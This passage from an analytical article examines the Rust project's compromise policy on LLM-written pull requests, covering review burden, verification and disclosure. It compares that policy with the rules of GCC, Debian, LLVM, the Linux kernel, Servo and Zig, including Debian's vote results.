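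For an optimization in rustc, the natural statement to prove would be that the optimized program always does the same thing as the original. Proving this would require a precise definition of what every relevant Rust program does when it runs, which is the job of Rust's operational semantics team. TC, who called verification a "superpower" for generative AI, also warned that a person has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended question.

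A reviewer who trusts the proof checker and understands the statement being proved may not need to follow each step of a complicated optimization. That could eventually make LLM-written changes acceptable where the policy now discourages them. But nobody can prove that an error message is helpful or that a new library function is worth adding. When the team wants to change the code, someone also has to know why it was designed the way it was. The policy currently requires the author and the reviewer to understand the code fully, and that would include code with a proof.

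Hardly anyone disputed that contributors must understand their work and stand behind it, which nikomatsakis listed as common ground. Contributors disagreed about whether people can gain that understanding by reading code that an LLM wrote. Jieyou Xu found it hard to form a mental model of code written by something else. Nadrieril called the idea that a person will review LLM-written code thoroughly "a sweet lie", because reviewing is more tiring and less fun than writing the code. The Clippy team member blyxyas used Copilot in an editor for three months and felt slower at reviewing and fixing bugs afterwards.

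Others described ways to keep control of the work. rami3l designed new testing functions for rustup, Rust's installer, and wrote some tests by hand. An LLM then followed these examples to do more than 80% of a large migration, and rami3l reviewed the result. rami3l had made the important decisions before the LLM began. Newcomers often can't make such decisions yet, which is why Ralf Jung, who works on Miri, thought LLMs could be great tools for experts but could prevent people who relied on them too early from becoming experts.

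This difficulty remains with stronger models, because an author who gets a correct answer on the first attempt has even less reason to work out why it is correct.

### Do reviewers have time?

Better models may even make reviews slower for a while. Benno Lossin, who works on Rust for the Linux kernel, wrote in the collection by nikomatsakis that LLM output had until recently been easy to ignore because it looked useless at first glance. By February it looked good, and finding its subtle mistakes took much more effort. Review gets easier only once mistakes are so rare that people can safely check less, and in the compiler they would have to be very rare.

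TC argued that if a contributor adds little understanding or work of their own to an LLM-written PR, the maintainers could use the same model themselves. They would then choose the task and write the instructions, and wouldn't have to relay questions to the model through a stranger. Better models may therefore not make such PRs more welcome, because they make an outsider's working code less valuable to the project and the outsider's knowledge and willingness to stay more valuable.

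LLMs could also save reviewers time by checking PRs. scottmcm doubted this, arguing that an LLM able to detect the real problems would have avoided them when it wrote the code. But checking something can be easier than producing it, and the reviewing model may have different instructions or more time. TC found carefully set-up models "surprisingly strong" reviewers, and Jung had heard of good results in the Linux kernel with instructions written for that project. Xu had tried Copilot's reviews a few times, and they corrected only spelling mistakes that the project's ordinary tests already catch. The policy allows advisory review bots, so teams can find out whether LLM reviews help without letting an LLM hold up a PR.

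Funding for maintainers might help more directly. Wood wanted Rust to accept it from AI companies, since their products had added to the maintainers' work. clarfonthey noted that AI companies and their backers were already among the Rust Foundation's largest sponsors, and wanted the sponsors' preferences to have no influence on the policy. These positions are compatible if the money comes without conditions. But paying reviewers wouldn't satisfy Cyborus04 or help authors understand their code.

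### The case for a compromise

Nelson argued for the policy without settling these disagreements. The project was already receiving LLM-written PRs and closing some under rules that newcomers couldn't easily find. With public rules, authors know what to expect. Reviewers who dislike LLM-written code can decline it without defending their reasons, and people who learn with LLMs can keep doing so in private. One participant in *Rust-lang/rust LLM policy* called the result a "solid transient optimum" until the project could agree on something broader.

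Jayan Sunil, who helps sort Rust's bug reports, warned in February that any official permission could encourage people who previously felt guilty about submitting slop. The policy reduces this risk by requiring a reviewer to agree in advance. The risk would be greater under a permissive rule that only asked authors to be responsible, because careless authors often believe they are being responsible.

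The compromise deals best with reviewers' time, because reviewers decide how much LLM-written code to accept. It is less convincing on quality, because it makes a well-tested LLM-written change harder to merge than an equally good handwritten one. That may be reasonable while reviewers have few other ways to judge what an author understands, but the project will need to reconsider it if proofs or better tools make the code itself easier to trust.

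The planned survey could at least replace some of the guesses about what contributors want. Its questions could cover how many would leave under a ban, how many would leave under looser rules, and whether they object to LLMs themselves or only to careless use. The project doesn't appear to have published any results. The survey is meant for maintainers and recent contributors, so it may miss people who never started contributing and people like olivia-fl, who had already stopped because of LLMs.

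## How do other open-source projects' rules differ?

Some open-source projects refuse nearly all LLM-written code, while others accept it from anyone who has checked it. The table compares rust-lang/rust with six of them. GCC is an older collection of compilers, and Debian is a version of Linux that volunteers assemble from thousands of programs. LLVM generates machine code for rustc. Servo is a browser engine written largely in Rust, and Zig is another programming language for low-level software.

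| Project | LLM-written code | Disclosure | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| rust-lang/rust | Allowed under the conditions of the experiment | Required | Reviewers' time and trust in authors |
| GCC | Refused above about 15 lines, except in tests | Required | Copyright |
| Debian | Allowed | Encouraged | Contributors' own responsibility |
| LLVM | Allowed if the contributor has reviewed it | Expected for substantial amounts | Reviewers' time |
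| Linux kernel | Allowed, but maintainers may refuse it | Expected in the message that introduces a patch | A person who answers for the code |
| Servo (May 2025) | Banned | – | Reviewers' time, correctness and ethics |
| Zig | Banned | – | Training new contributors |

Many projects have no rules on AI contributions. In the Linux Foundation Research survey behind the estimate that a quarter of PRs are slop, 119 of the 234 respondents answered a question about their project's AI policy. According to Rudra, 35% said their project had a formal policy permitting AI use, 10% said it banned AI contributions, 23% said it planned to write a policy, and 32% said it had no policy and no plans for one.

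The 35% is about 42 people, some of whom may work on the same project, so it isn't a share of projects. Rudra doesn't quote the question's exact wording, so it's unclear how someone from a project like Rust should have answered. The 35% could cover both a policy that permits LLM-written code freely and one that permits it only under five conditions.

### GCC counts lines

GCC's steering committee set up a working group on 24 April 2026 because contributors wanted to know whether they could use AI. The group had four members, led by Jonathan Wakely, and at most three months to make a first assessment (GCC, 2026). The committee announced the policy on 29 July, a week before Nelson's announcement.

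Under GCC's *AI Policy*, the project declines "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from LLM output. According to It's FOSS, GCC's parent project, GNU, sets the threshold at around 15 lines, and several small changes from one person can add up to it. As in Rust, editing LLM output doesn't necessarily make it acceptable. The rule can also cover output that a person has rewritten, according to Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code*.

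GCC's policy implies a concern about copyright. GNU Binutils, a sister project that maintains tools programmers use alongside GCC, explicitly refuses LLM-generated patches because their copyright status is unclear. An LLM might reproduce someone else's code, which GCC would then be distributing without permission. The output might also belong to nobody, and GCC relies on copyright to enforce its license, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code.

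Rust's maintainers kept copyright out of the discussion of their policy. Rust would lose less than GCC if nobody owned the copyright to a piece of its code, because Rust's licenses place few conditions on reuse. Both projects face the same risk of copying someone else's code.

GCC makes an exception for tests. Maintainers may accept them at any length, even if an LLM wrote them entirely. The blog post *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026) connects this exception to how easily a project can remove a bad test. Other code rarely depends on a test, so GCC could delete one without rewriting part of the compiler. Binutils applies its ban to tests too.

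The two projects can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same kind of change. Suppose an outside contributor has an LLM write a ten-line change to an optimization. A GCC maintainer may accept it if the contributor marks it, but Rust's policy forbids it if a mistake could break soundness. If the LLM instead writes 60 lines for an internal link checker, Rust can accept them with good tests and a willing reviewer, but GCC has to decline them.

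Other parts of the two policies are similar. GCC's contributors may use LLMs to find bugs, debug and support their own review of patches, as long as none of the output ends up in a contribution. GCC also exempts code it imports from elsewhere, as Rust does with its subtrees. But GCC's maintainers have committed to reviewing their policy by the start of 2027, while Rust's experiment has no such deadline.

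### Debian voted

Debian's developers can settle a dispute with a general resolution, on which all of them may vote. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), discussion began on 24 July with a proposal by Matthias Geiger to forbid contributions written with LLMs. When voting ended on 28 August, the ballot had eight proposals.

Voters ranked the options, and Debian compared every pair by counting how many voters ranked each above the other. A proposal also had to beat "None of the above". Most needed only a simple majority to do so, but Geiger's ban needed three times as many votes for it as against it because it would have amended Debian's Social Contract, one of the project's founding documents.

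The figures below come from Debian's (2026) official count of 425 votes. The descriptions follow a ballot comparison on Debian's website that its author made with AI help.

| Option | Position | For and against, compared with "None of the above" | For and against, compared with option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban LLM contributions through the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| 2 | Allow them with conditions, including disclosure | 267–139 | 148–203 |
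| 3 | Reject LLMs as far as practical | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| 4 | Accept them for Debian's own work, with disclosure | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| 5 | Neither endorse nor prohibit; encourage disclosure | 281–126 | – |
| 6 | Encourage contributors to avoid LLMs where practical | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| 7 | Ban LLM output but allow LLMs as an aid | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8 | Discourage LLMs because of climate damage | 225–176 | 154–244 |

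Marc Haber's option 5 beat every other option. Geiger's ban would have failed even without the three-to-one rule. Option 7 was also a ban, but more voters ranked it above "None of the above" than below. A majority of those with a preference between the two apparently found a ban on LLM output acceptable, though most preferred option 5.

Option 2, the closest rival, would have required disclosure. Its defeat suggests that Debian's developers preferred voluntary disclosure, but the two texts also differed in other ways.

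The adopted text changes little about how Debian reviews code. As Pogorelec (2026) explained in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, contributors remain responsible for whatever they submit and must read and test it first. They should discuss bulk changes in advance. They may not give secrets, such as passwords or unpublished security flaws, to an outside AI service without authorization. Rust's policy doesn't address sharing secrets with AI services.

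Debian takes no position on whether anyone can own LLM output. According to the text quoted in Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, contributors should avoid material "whose legal status they cannot reasonably justify". GCC's steering committee settled the legal question for all its contributors, while Debian's contributors must each judge it for every contribution. Few volunteers can do that well, because an LLM's output doesn't show which existing code it resembles.

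### LLVM and Linux want a person to answer for the code

The policies of LLVM and the Linux kernel are closest to what some critics of the Rust policy wanted. Both projects let contributors use whatever tools they like and hold them responsible for the result.

LLVM asks contributors to label PRs that contain substantial amounts of generated content. The label can go in the description or commit message, for example, and is meant to help reviewers, not to track which code an LLM wrote. LLVM also allows LLM-written documentation if the contributor checks and edits it first, but Rust forbids it even then.

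LLVM is stricter than Rust in two ways. It forbids AI tools for issues labeled "good first issue", while the Rust Project's guide only advises against using LLMs for easy issues. It also bans review tools that publish comments before a person has checked them, but Rust allows such tools with a maintainer's approval.

Under LLVM's "golden rule", the benefit of a contribution has to outweigh the work of reviewing it. LLVM calls contributions that fail this test "extractive". If a maintainer thinks a PR breaks the policy, they post a standard message asking the author to justify it, and the author can respond by making the change smaller or more useful. Moderators may lock the conversation if the author doesn't improve the PR. One of the policy's examples of a valuable PR includes a proof from Alive2, the kind of tool scottmcm wanted before trusting LLMs with Rust's optimizations.

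A maintainer can apply this rule without knowing whether a contributor used an LLM. It resembles the Rust compiler team's 2025 rule on burdensome PRs, and both work less well when a PR looks polished.

The Linux kernel's rules grew out of a discussion at its 2025 Maintainers Summit. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the maintainers there agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools. Under the current version of the kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, only a person may add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. That person must review everything an LLM generated and take full responsibility for it.

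The Linux kernel's instructions for AI tools are almost the opposite of Rust's. An agent working on a soundness bug in rust-lang/rust must stop once it has a failing test, whereas an assistant that finds a bug in the kernel must also write a fix, because it is nearly always "able to fix it". It must test the fix, drop it if it doesn't work, and leave any submission to a person. The kernel's maintainers adopted these steps because unverified reports and untested fixes were wasting their time.

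### How Linux gave up its disclosure tag

Until this autumn, kernel contributors also had to add an "Assisted-by" line to patches that an LLM had helped with. At first it named the model. On 1 July, Christian Brauner (2026) proposed shortening it to "Assisted-by: LLM", and the maintainers accepted this. Jeff Layton wanted to remove the line altogether, arguing that contributors didn't use it consistently and that nobody had said what the information was for.

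Sasha Levin took up the idea in October with figures from Linux 7.3. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that about 10% of 18,533 commits had the tag, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know the tag was required, and others left it out on purpose. On the kernel mailing list, one developer had argued that such a rule penalizes people who disclose, "so obviously they won't". Another replied that hiding LLM use can also hurt contributors, because maintainers trust them less if they find out.

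Levin proposed that clear expectations are useful even if some people ignore them, a view Nelson shares, but Laurent Pinchart objected. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected the idea of restricting tools at all. He suggested sarcastically that the project could also ban compilers and make developers write machine code to prove that they understood their programs.

The comparison between LLMs and compilers is flawed because programmers can usually rely on a compiler to preserve the meaning of what they wrote, while an LLM decides much of what a program does when it turns a short request into code. Still, Torvalds agreed with Rust's maintainers on the main point, that developers must understand what they submit.

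The September version of the Linux kernel's document still required the tag, but the requirement was gone by November. Contributors must still disclose their tools, now in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* suggests listing the tools and the affected parts of the code, along with the prompts if there were only a few. The guidelines don't apply to spelling corrections, completed names or mechanical renaming, so a developer with painful wrists wouldn't have to report each completed word, though they would in rust-lang/rust.

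Each maintainer decides what to do with the information. They can treat the patch like any other, ask for extra tests, review it after human-written work, or reject it outright. Rust's reviewers are also free to refuse.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post, objected that people who find a serious defect will no longer easily know whether an LLM introduced it. It also argued that the kernel's license will become unenforceable in the United States, because anyone claiming copyright there has to say which parts AI generated. This goes too far, because the guidance LPAR quotes still lets people claim what they wrote themselves. But identifying the human-written parts years later will be harder without a record in the code's history.

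### The bans at Servo and Zig

Servo bans AI-generated code, documentation, issues and comments. Willison (2025) quotes its reasons, starting with the burden on maintainers, who had received plausible-looking code that contributors didn't understand and often hadn't tested. Servo also cited correctness and security, which matter in a browser because it constantly handles untrusted data. The Libre News' *Should FOSS allow AI contributions* adds that Servo's maintainers object on ethical grounds to supporting, even indirectly, tools that companies use to "justify layoffs".

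In the 2024 pull request that introduced Servo's ban, someone suggested an exception for authors who had made reasonable efforts to check the code. The version of the ban Willison quoted has no such exception. Checking would at least partly address the concern about correctness, but not the ethical objection.

In 2025 Servo's Technical Steering Committee voted for two proposals to relax the ban. In *Generative AI in Servo* (2025), a committee member who had helped write the ban called it a mistake both to vote for the proposals and to ask for the community's opinion only afterward. Willison quoted the ban a month later, so it hadn't been removed by then. It is unclear whether Servo has since relaxed it.

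Zig's *Code of Conduct* is stricter still. It forbids LLM-generated code and prose, paraphrasing LLM output, and using an LLM to correct spelling. People may write in their own language but may not use an LLM to translate. In rust-lang/rust, a contributor may study an LLM's solution and then write their own, but in Zig this would at least come close to paraphrasing.

Zig's reason for banning LLM contributions is almost the same as Nelson's. *Zig's anti-LLM contribution policy* (De Deyne, 2026) reports that Zig's core team reviews PRs mainly to help new contributors become trusted and productive, and secondarily to get the code. De Deyne didn't think a ban made sense for most projects but found it an interesting fit for a programming language, where changes require deep knowledge.

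Zig's ban has discouraged at least one contribution. Bun, a program for running JavaScript that Anthropic bought in December 2025, is written in Zig, and its developers maintain their own copy of Zig's compiler. Willison (2026) reported that they had made Bun compile four times faster but, because of the ban, didn't plan to offer the change to Zig. A Zig contributor explained separately why the project wouldn't have accepted the change anyway, so Zig may have lost less to the ban than a fourfold speedup.

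### Similar reasons, different rules

Projects that share a concern about reviewers' time can still choose different rules. LLVM, Zig and Rust all say that review is how they find and train future maintainers, but LLVM requires authors to do more checking before they ask for a review, Zig bans LLMs, and Rust makes authors find a volunteer reviewer. Legal and moral concerns leave fewer options. Thorough tests don't settle who owns the code, which is GCC's concern, and someone who objects to how companies build LLMs would still object to a well-reviewed patch.

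Some of the remaining difference comes from how projects make decisions. GCC's steering committee could adopt a restrictive rule without asking every maintainer to sign it. Servo's committee had the same kind of power. Its vote to relax the ban shows the drawback, because at least one committee member thought the people affected were consulted too late.

Debian's vote produced a clear winner five weeks after the formal discussion began. Voters could also decide directly on the arguments that Nelson had kept out of Rust's pull request. The statement about climate damage lost to option 5, but more voters ranked it above "None of the above" than below, which gives Debian a rough measure of how many developers share that concern. Rust will have no comparable measure until its survey produces results.

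On the other hand, a majority can outvote everyone else. Rust's opponents of LLMs could have blocked the policy, and the policy lets them refuse LLM-written code and bans LLM-written documentation. Debian's opponents got a text that encourages disclosure. Haber later regretted "the loss of contributors", but acknowledged that people would have left whichever side won. Many people had to be able to accept Rust's policy, which is probably why it is a compromise and why it is longer and more complicated.

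### Does one kind of rule work better?

Hora and colleagues counted the requirements in 281 policies, but no published study appears to have measured yet whether projects with one kind of rule get better code, lose fewer reviewers or keep more newcomers than projects with another.

If kernel developers are right that far more than 10% of commits involved AI, the kernel's required tag mostly showed which contributors were willing to use it. Rust's circuit breaker depends on similar labels, so it could have the same problem. Rust may get better disclosure, though, because its template includes a direct question for every author, while many kernel contributors had never heard of the tag.

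The kernel's rule, which permits AI use but holds humans responsible for what they submit, hasn't solved its shortage of reviewers either. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that one reviewer gave up the role because of the time wasted on AI slop. One resignation doesn't show that a ban would have worked better, since people who ignore a disclosure rule may also ignore a ban.

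Comparing projects with different rules would be difficult even with more data. Projects that receive the most slop have the strongest reason to adopt strict rules, so a simple comparison could make strict rules appear to cause it. A fairer test would follow similar projects from before they adopted their rules, and count reviewers' hours and returning newcomers as well as merged PRs. GCC and rust-lang/rust are a promising pair because both are compilers and chose very different rules in the same summer. However, GCC could change its policy as early as January.
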